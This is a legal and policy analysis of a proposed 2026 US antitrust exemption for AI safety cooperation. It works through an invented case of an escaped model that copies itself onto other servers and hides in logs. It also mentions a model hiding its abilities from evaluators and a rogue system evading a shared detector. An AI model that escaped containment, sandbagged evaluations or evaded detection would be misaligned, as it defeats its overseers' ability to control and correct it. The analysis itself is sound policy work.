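U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsor the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, lead the House version. The sponsors promote the bill mainly as a defence against distillation. Their one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Sen. Adam Schiff's office, 2026), cites roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Chinese developers used to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

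The text goes well beyond distillation. It protects cooperation against the potential for an AI system to do any of six things:

1. Be stolen, distilled, turned into a weapon, developed or deployed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by a company they control, in a way that seriously threatens national security.

2. Substantially help somebody to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.

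3. Disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause its operators to lose control of it, with a likely significant effect on security or on national public health or safety.

4. Substantially reduce the ability of its developer, operator, auditor or a public authority to oversee, contain or shut it down, if they have the authority or responsibility to do so.

5. Improve its own or another system's capabilities autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.

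6. Be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the first five, or that benefits one of the four countries.

The fourth risk describes a rogue system almost exactly. Because the July bill refers to the "potential" for harm, A could rely on it to share a warning before its model escaped, for instance when a test showed that the model was hiding its abilities from evaluators. The bill would also cover a warning about a model that explains how to grow a pathogen. The 2015 Act on cyber threat information probably covers neither warning.

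### What the companies would have to prove

Two or more companies could exchange information or "assistance" about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data, personnel and other resources. The companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of identifying, testing, preventing, investigating, mitigating or similarly protecting against the risk.

The bill's definition of "exclusive" allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes, but gives no percentage. Federal tax rules for charities contain a similar phrase, and a judge might look to them. The Supreme Court held in 1945 that a single substantial purpose outside the permitted ones disqualifies an organisation from the exemption, however good its other work is. If A's team had C's 10,000 chips for 14 days and spent one of those days speeding up B's coding assistant, that would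 be 7% of the loan, and a plaintiff would call it substantial.

Mixed motives would cause more trouble than stray chip-hours. B wants to repair the flaw because it is dangerous, but also because customers will leave otherwise. A sensible judge would treat the second reason as part of the first, but a plaintiff's lawyer would look for an email in which someone at C welcomed the chance to slow down F, the small developer.

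The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. This matters for B's lawyer on Saturday evening because a judge can seldom accept such a defence before the two sides have exchanged documents and testimony. The 2015 Act separately requires courts to dismiss suits over threat indicators promptly, but the July bill has no equivalent rule. B could expect to win, but the case could still take a year and cost it several million dollars.

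A company that receives information or assistance would also have to use it for a covered purpose and maintain reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. A company without those controls would lose its exemption, but the sender would keep its own.

The protection for information and assistance does not extend to price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of prices and costs. This list closely follows the one in the 2015 Act, but leaves out that Act's exclusions for exchanges of customer lists and of plans for future competition. So under the July bill, A could tell B that it is about to withdraw its best-selling model, and D could send E the names of affected customers, if they did so for the permitted purpose. Privacy law would still apply to the names.

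The exemption applies to state as well as federal antitrust law. It has no expiry date, but it takes its definition of "antitrust laws" from the 2015 Act, which is due to lapse on 11 December. A lapse would probably not harm the July bill, because American courts usually treat a reference to a specific provision as if Congress had copied its text into the new law. The sponsors could remove the doubt by writing the definition into the bill.

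### Agreed delays

A separate clause covers agreements to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. No existing American exemption covers such agreements between AI developers unless the government first sets up an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

The companies' only purpose must be to reduce a covered risk. Before the delay begins, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill does not require the department to approve the plan and sets no waiting period, so A, B and C could email the notice at nine on Saturday evening and switch off their coding assistants at ten.

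The department would have to keep the notice from the public and could use it only to seek an injunction. The cooperative research statute, by contrast, makes a summary public. The bill does not clearly prevent subscribers from demanding the companies' own copy of the notice in a lawsuit.

The delay clause has no time limit and doesn't require the companies to choose the shortest or narrowest measure that would work. A judge would not weigh the benefit to the public against the harm to subscribers. Three developers could use the clause for a two-week repair or a year's halt in training, if they could prove their purpose. Just Security expects other uses too. For example, several developers might agree to give the government 90 days with each new model before release, because none of them would want to accept that delay alone. The June 2026 executive order asks for no more than 30 days.

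The attorney general could ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies fail to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the department shows that their action is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if they meant well. Higher prices or worse products would not be enough to stop it.

An administration worried mainly about China could rely heavily on the second ground. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that the American lead over foreign models has shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The department could argue that a six-month halt in American training would use up the lead and leave the most dangerous capabilities in the hands of a hostile state, the first risk on the list. It would have a much weaker argument against a two-week suspension of three coding assistants.

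### The invented case under the bill

A's warning to the others would clearly be exempt, as would the replies from D and E about which servers the copies used. The small hosting firms might lack the internal controls the bill requires, but they don't compete with A and face little antitrust risk anyway. D would still have to rely on the 2015 Act or get a customer's consent before sending A the contents of that customer's files, because the July bill doesn't protect against privacy or contract claims.

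The bill's definition of assistance covers almost every item in the pool. C's chips are hardware, B's tracing model is software, and the engineers are personnel. The companies would not have to sign a contract or file anything for this part of the plan. They could not exclude F for commercial reasons, because that would not serve the permitted purpose and might also be a boycott.

The joint suspension would be exempt if the companies sent the notice in time. In it, they might explain that A's model escaped through a flaw that B's and C's models may share, and that all three will withdraw their coding assistants for up to 14 days while they check. If they needed a third week, they should send a second notice, because the first would have covered only 14 days. They should not agree on how much to refund subscribers, because that would be an agreement about price and would not reduce the risk.

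If the defence succeeded, the subscribers in the earlier example would recover nothing under antitrust law. If it failed, the companies would face the usual $90 million. Subscribers might also sue under a state consumer protection law, because the bill exempts companies only from antitrust claims. The bill has no clause on past conduct, so it would be unlikely to help the four defendants in *Buist*, who are accused of agreeing to slow down in September 2026.

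The joint refusal of service is the hardest part to classify. F denies that its model has escaped and keeps launching copies, so D and E want to deny F service. The clause about information and assistance has an exclusion for boycotts, but the exclusion refers only to that clause. D and E could instead send the Justice Department a notice under the delay clause and argue that they are limiting the "deployment" and "use" of F's model, since the model cannot run without servers.

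The wording allows this argument, because the bill does not specify whose AI the companies may limit. But the sponsors' summary lists boycotts among the conduct that "stays illegal", without distinguishing between the clauses, and the Supreme Court has long told judges to interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly. A judge who did so might decide that companies may delay only their own systems. Even if a judge accepted the argument, D and E could refuse to run F's model but not F's payroll software. Congress could settle the point by adding one sentence on suspending service to a system that its owner cannot or will not control.

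The bill would not change the law on the other two parts of the plan. An engineer at A who deletes a copy from a stranger's server without permission would still risk prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the hospital that lost its appointment system could still sue for negligence. A Commerce Department licence requirement would still apply to B's foreign engineers. European, British and Chinese competition authorities could investigate the suspension, because the bill would permit it but not require it. Foreign companies could use the American exemption, because the definition excludes foreign governments and bodies they control but not private firms.

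### Progress in Congress

The sponsors first tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Schiff and Banks filed it as an amendment on 13 July, ten days before they introduced it as a separate bill. Hugging Face had not yet disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so the clause on loss of control was not a reaction to it. The amendment's text is in the Congressional Record (2026), after *Senate Resolution 801*, marked "ordered to lie on the table". This means the Senate could take it up later, but it was not a vote.

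The July bill is mostly clearer than the amendment. The amendment protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for a delay, which left room to doubt whether it covered the delay itself. The bill covers companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements". It also adds distillation to the first risk. But it no longer counts harm to national economic security as a reason to protect critical infrastructure, so a rogue system that drained bank accounts without endangering anyone might have fitted the amendment more easily, though it would usually fall under the bill's fourth risk.

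The attempt seems to have come close. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year but apparently lost it in later negotiations. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). As of 5 December there has been no public report that negotiators have restored the exemption.

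The separate bill has not moved much either. The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). The House version, H.R. 9914, went to the House Judiciary Committee. The press has reported no hearing or vote on either. Both will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

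The proposed safe harbours have broad support. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), an announcement from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, lists endorsements from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the Future of Life Institute, the America First Policy Institute and several trade associations. Google is the only frontier developer on the list. According to the announcement, the exemption would cover agreements made through the Frontier Model Forum or through two federal centres for AI security. The bill mentions none of these bodies, but its general wording would probably cover companies that worked through them.

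The Trump administration has been much less receptive to what the companies want. By October, the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" refers to the suspicion that the leading companies want protection from competitors. The administration was criticising the broad exemption, but the delay clause in the July bill could also cover a joint slowdown.

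Three proposals are more ambitious and would regulate frontier AI directly: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The publication Transformer reported in early December that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan also co-sponsors the July bill, so both she and Schiff support an antitrust exemption alongside their regulatory proposals.

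A regulator's power to block models would help A's plan even if the statute never mentioned antitrust, because D and E could cut off F under an order. A, B and C would still need other protection to pool their engineers or suspend models the regulator had not named.

### Amending older laws

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, March 2026) proposes several other routes, building on Felstead's longer 2025 article. One is for Congress to amend the cooperative research statute of 1984 and 1993, which does not cover agreements to restrict output outside the joint venture. The amendment would permit such restrictions when they are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk. A specific event, such as a newly found vulnerability or dangerous ability, would trigger the permission, and the process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review.

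These limits are stricter than anything in the July bill's delay clause. They would make it harder for three developers to turn a two-week repair into an indefinite agreement not to compete. Review might also be slow, depending on who did it and when.

If the amendment only moved safety pauses from the per se rule to the rule of reason, a court would still weigh only their effects on competition. A, B and C could lose even if they proved that their suspension had prevented a biological attack. Congress would have to specify in the statute that a court may also weigh the danger avoided, or that a restriction meeting the conditions is lawful.

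Under the July bill, the companies would owe nothing if they proved their defence and $90 million if they failed. Under an amended research statute, they would owe at most the actual loss of $30 million, plus interest and costs, if they had notified the agencies. Ignoring interest and costs, the bill would give them a lower expected payment only if their chance of losing under it were less than a third of their chance of losing under the amended statute. Congress could also combine the two approaches by limiting damages to the actual loss when companies had sent the notice but could not prove their purpose.

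Felstead's second route is an exemption modelled on the 2015 Act, created either by amending it or by passing a new law. The July bill largely follows that suggestion and adds the clause on delays. Felstead sees some merit in the view that the 2015 Act already covers the exchange of some safety research, but thinks it prudent for Congress to make this explicit.

| Proposal | Who must act | Effect on a joint suspension | If subscribers sue |
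|---|---|---|---|
| July bill | Congress | Exempt after notice to the Justice Department | Nothing to pay if the companies prove their defence, treble damages if not |
| Amended research statute | Congress | Permitted after a specific trigger, for a limited time | Actual damages at most, if the companies notified the agencies |
| Wider 2015 Act | Congress | None, if limited to sharing information | Treble damages |
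| New agency guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Could promise not to challenge it | Treble damages |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Could clear one described plan | Treble damages |

### New guidance from the agencies

The Justice Department and the FTC could act without waiting for Congress. In February 2026 they requested public comments on a replacement for the withdrawn 2000 guidelines, which gave AI safety groups a chance to ask for guidance. According to Just Security, RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Law Reform Institute, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center submitted comments asking for guidance on AI security. Several of these usually argue for less regulation, so support for the idea extends beyond people who want AI development to slow down.

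Other comments, such as those from ICLE, ITIF and the American Antitrust Institute, focused on the general rules. A, B and C would gain more from a paragraph stating that the agencies will treat technical information about an escaped model as they already treat a threat signature, and will judge a temporary emergency team by the rule of reason.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, may be willing to go that far. In December 2024, as a commissioner, he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, and Felstead takes this as a sign that the commission may want new ones. But in September 2026 Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree on development limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Guidance on warnings and joint research therefore looks much more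 likely than guidance that approves a pause.

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious company lawyers were unlikely to let ordinary employees cooperate much with their counterparts at rival companies. In A's emergency, the useful conversation is between two engineers who both know how the model hides in a server log. Even modest published guidance could let the lawyers approve such a call in advance, with a short list of forbidden subjects.

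Felstead also suggests that the Justice Department could encourage developers to ask for business review letters, instead of waiting for them to come forward.

### What guidance cannot do

Guidance would remove most of the risk of prison, because the Justice Department would be very unlikely to charge people for following its own advice. But state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers in *Buist*, could still sue. A judge might find the agencies' reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

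A later administration can also withdraw the guidelines, and the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines in a single day. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to bring a damages claim. If A, B and C relied on new guidelines in 2027 and the next administration withdrew them in 2029, subscribers could still sue over the 2027 suspension and cite the withdrawal as evidence that the guidelines had been wrong.

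Congress faced the same weakness in cybersecurity, and passed the 2015 Act 20 months after the agencies published their statement on sharing threat data. Just Security concedes that the Act may not have moved the boundaries of antitrust law very much, but argues that it gave companies the certainty their lawyers had lacked. The parts of the July bill on warnings and pooling would probably have the same effect, as they mostly cover conduct that a court would allow today. The clause on delays would go further by permitting an agreement that a court might now condemn without hearing the reasons for it.

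## Is antitrust the real obstacle, and would an exemption do harm?

Fear of antitrust law has probably kept rival AI developers from some useful cooperation, but commercial rivalry and other legal risks have held them back at least as much. Most objections to an exemption concern agreements to slow AI development, and they apply much less to emergency help in stopping a system that has already escaped.

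### The evidence that lawyers hold companies back

Just Security makes the fullest case that antitrust is an obstacle, calling fears of it "a central factor" that deters developers from working together on AI risks. It relies on the companies' own appeals to government, employees' off-the-record remarks and the testimony of Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. All of this evidence comes from the industry that would benefit from an exemption. The article's writers also disclose an interest. In 2025 they drafted a legislative proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute, which later advised the sponsors of the July 2026 bill and supports its passage.

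Meserole's testimony deserves the most weight because it was specific. He told Congress that the Forum's members had never discussed how to counter distillation, and named antitrust law as the reason. The members largely share a commercial interest in countering distillation, since it helps Chinese competitors catch up with all of them. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025, but only 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. If rivalry were the main obstacle, the companies should have found it easiest to cooperate on distillation.

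Rivalry might still explain part of their silence. To compare suspicious accounts, a developer has to reveal how it detects distillers and which of its large customers it suspects.

Just Security argues that legal review takes so long that busy researchers don't ask for permission to call a competitor. If so, legal review would deter some calls without a lawyer ever refusing one, and nobody could count them.

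### Cooperation that goes ahead anyway

The leading developers are cooperating on safety without an exemption. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a joint standards body before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

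The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that a new organisation, funded mostly by industry, test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) explains that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. But that authority answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in 1975 the Supreme Court held that the Commission's supervision exempted some joint conduct in the securities industry from antitrust law. A private AI body would have no such protection, so the companies' lawyers must think that cooperation on testing is reasonably safe without it.

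OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited the airlines as a precedent for such work, according to a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal carried. The comparison is good for warnings, because US airlines have pooled data on hazards and near misses since 2007 in a programme that a non-profit runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. But it is a poor precedent for a joint halt, because American, Southwest and United kept flying the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash, in March 2019, until the government grounded it.

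No antitrust agency has publicly challenged safety cooperation between AI developers. The FTC came closest in 2024, when it began a study of investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic, but that study concerned commercial deals and ended in a report. The lack of challenges doesn't prove that the fear of antitrust enforcement is baseless, because cautious companies give the agencies little to challenge.

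Customers have been quicker to act than the agencies. The subscribers in *Buist* sued three days after Lehane disclosed the companies' joint work. Until then, company lawyers could cite only a hypothetical lawsuit. But the complaint is about slowing development, and a lawyer who cited it as a reason not to warn a rival about an escaped model would be reading it too broadly.

### Reasons unrelated to antitrust

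Fortune reported in July that experts thought no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated.

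An agreement to suspend together would solve that problem but could expose the developers to antitrust damages. In the earlier example, B loses $24 million in business over the following year if it suspends its coding assistant alone. If A, B and C all suspend theirs, B keeps most of that money, but subscribers who have received no refunds may win $90 million. American antitrust law lets them collect the full amount from any one defendant, and the Supreme Court held in 1981 that a defendant who pays cannot make the others contribute.

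Suppose that defending the case would cost B $3 million. The agreement then saves B $21 million before any award. If B expects to pay a third of the award, or $30 million, the agreement makes financial sense as long as B's chance of losing is below 70%. If B expects to pay all $90 million, that chance has to be below about 23%. A court may well hold a joint suspension illegal per se, so a careful lawyer could easily put the risk above 23%. Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to a joint suspension, and removing it would change what a company that cares only about money would do.

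Warnings are different, because an antitrust exemption would leave in place most of a company's reasons for not warning its rivals. A company that tells its rivals how its model escaped admits a failure, may lose customers, and gives evidence to anyone who sues it over the damage.

The July 2026 incident supports this explanation. The 2015 Act on cyber threat information was in force, and its antitrust exemption covered the technical traces of the break-in. Other AI executives still had to publicly ask OpenAI for details. OpenAI may have wanted to finish its investigation first, or it may have feared lawsuits and embarrassment. Competition law probably does not explain why it withheld information that Congress had already allowed rivals to share.

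### How to tell fear from unwillingness

Researchers could compare what the same companies share with and without legal cover. The 2015 Act protects Forum members when they exchange warnings about software vulnerabilities, but not when they warn each other about a model that can help make a biological weapon. If members share many warnings of the first kind and few of the second, the law is probably holding them back. If they share few of either kind, the obstacle is probably something else. The Forum could publish both counts without revealing what any warning contained.

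Requests for business review letters would be another sign that antitrust is the real obstacle. The Justice Department publishes these letters, and it has published none on safety cooperation between frontier developers. Just Security objects that the process takes months. That is a good objection in an emergency, but the companies disclosed the distillation campaigns early in 2026, so a request made then could have produced an answer by now. A developer that says it needs legal certainty is less convincing if it has never requested a letter.

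New agency guidance would provide a cleaner test, since researchers could count exchanges before and after it. The lapse of the 2015 Act in late 2025 was a rough version of this test. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance saw little change, but the lapse lasted only six weeks.

*Buist* may produce better evidence than any survey, because if the judge allows the case to proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages about the companies' joint safety work. Legal advice normally stays confidential, but a company that defends itself by saying it followed its lawyers' advice may have to disclose that advice.

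### The objections to an exemption

On 15 September FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told an audience at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He argued that the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors, and that an exemption would then let those companies stop competing with each other. A day earlier President Trump had dismissed the fears about AI as "a hoax", and in October Law360 reported that his administration regarded the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging".

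Ferguson's argument is strongest when a company asks for both regulation and an antitrust waiver. Anthropic has done so, but OpenAI told reporters on the day of his speech that it supported regulation and saw no need for a waiver. An exemption alone would not keep anyone out of the market. Just Security adds that start-ups could use the July bill too.

The leading companies could still use an exemption against outsiders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails, and wrote that the dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with the companies he criticises, but his concern is reasonable. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), both companies warn officials about powerful open-weight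 models, and companies that sell closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones.

Suppose a rogue system runs on an open-weight model that F published. If A, B and C decide together whether cloud providers may keep hosting F's model, they profit from banning it. An official or an independent body should make that decision, and the three companies should only supply evidence.

Two Republican senators rejected an exemption outright at a hearing on 15 September, according to a Politico account reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026). Josh Hawley said "Absolutely not" to an exemption that would let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude. Ted Cruz told the companies, "if you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't," and said he thought they were using the danger to secure a monopoly.

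Supporters of the July bill reply that its conditions, such as notifying the Justice Department before any joint delay, guard against collusion. Just Security says they make abuse "highly unlikely". That may be too confident, because the notices are secret and subscribers might never learn why a product disappeared. Enforcement would also depend on a department whose priorities change with each administration.

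Most of the antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted wanted guidance from the agencies instead of a statute. One doubted that Congress could write a coherent exemption. Another feared that new technology would make a statute obsolete, and preferred guidance because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it. That flexibility is a problem for B's lawyer, because B needs to know that what it does on Saturday will still be lawful in three years. Guidance also cannot stop a suit by subscribers. Another contributor preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives.

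Hanley and Rao, who called the exemption request a ruse, proposed a structure for AI safety talks until Washington offers real leadership. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides for one kind of supervised talks, with a federal employee in every meeting. This answers much of Hawley's objection, because officials would hear what the companies said to each other. Supervision would not be enough in an emergency unless the companies had already agreed who could act between meetings.

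An exemption could also make AI less safe. If all the developers relied on one shared detector, a rogue system that learned to evade it could hide from all of them. Companies with permission to cooperate may also agree to hold back a safeguard, as the Justice Department accused American car makers of doing when it alleged that their joint smog programme delayed pollution controls. If Congress lists the risks that companies may cooperate on, cautious lawyers may treat every unlisted risk as forbidden, even where courts would have allowed a warning. The statute should therefore state that it does not make any other cooperation unlawful.

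### Permission to slow down and permission to help

The public debate has confused two requests. Amodei asked for a waiver as part of a plan to slow the whole industry. In the invented case, A needs rivals to trace stolen accounts, lend chips and help remove copies of one escaped model. The July bill covers both, which has added to the confusion. Claims Journal described it as a narrow exemption for sharing information, but the bill's clause on delays would permit a one-year halt in training.

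The critics were mostly responding to the first request. Ferguson spoke days after Amodei's essay, and the Chamber asked its contributors only about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Several contributors thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation, which suggests they would not object to a joint tracing team.

Cruz's advice applies well to a company that is still training a dangerous model, because it can stop. It does not help A, whose model is already running on other people's servers, and the copies would keep spreading even if A shut down its entire business that evening.

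The financial incentives differ too. Developers that agree to improve their products more slowly can save on training while subscribers keep paying the same price, so Ferguson's suspicion is sensible there. Emergency help mostly costs money. C gives up about $10 million worth of chip time, and B lends a model that its rivals could learn from. These losses make a cartel unlikely, though B or C might hope to learn A's secrets in return.

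Outsiders can also check an emergency more easily than a claim that AI is advancing too fast. D can use its logs to prove that copies are running on stolen accounts, and an independent security firm can confirm it. Proving that the emergency is over is harder, because no one may be certain that the last copy is gone. Companies that want to go on working together could keep citing that doubt, so permission to help needs an end date, and an outsider should decide on any extension.

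Hawley, who rejected exemptions even for conversations about making AI safer, is partly right, because engineers from three rivals who share an office for a month will learn things that make later collusion easier. Separate teams, a lawyer or official at the meetings, and records that investigators can read would reduce this risk. Refusing all cooperation would remove it, but A would then have to fight the escaped model without help from the companies that hold most of the evidence.

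A joint suspension of products is meant as emergency help, since A, B and C want to find a flaw before it lets another model escape, but it affects subscribers in the same way as a slowdown. Congress could distinguish emergency suspensions from slowdowns by permitting a suspension only after a confirmed escape, only for models that plausibly share the flaw, and for no more than 14 days without official approval. The delay clause in the July bill has none of these limits.

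A mistaken exemption would also do less harm if it covered only emergency help, most of which is probably lawful already. An exemption for agreed slowdowns would change the law much more, so it would be more useful if companies sincerely want to pause and more dangerous if they do not. If this Congress does not pass the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, and they could then put the two permissions in separate bills so that members who distrust a slowdown could still vote for emergency help.
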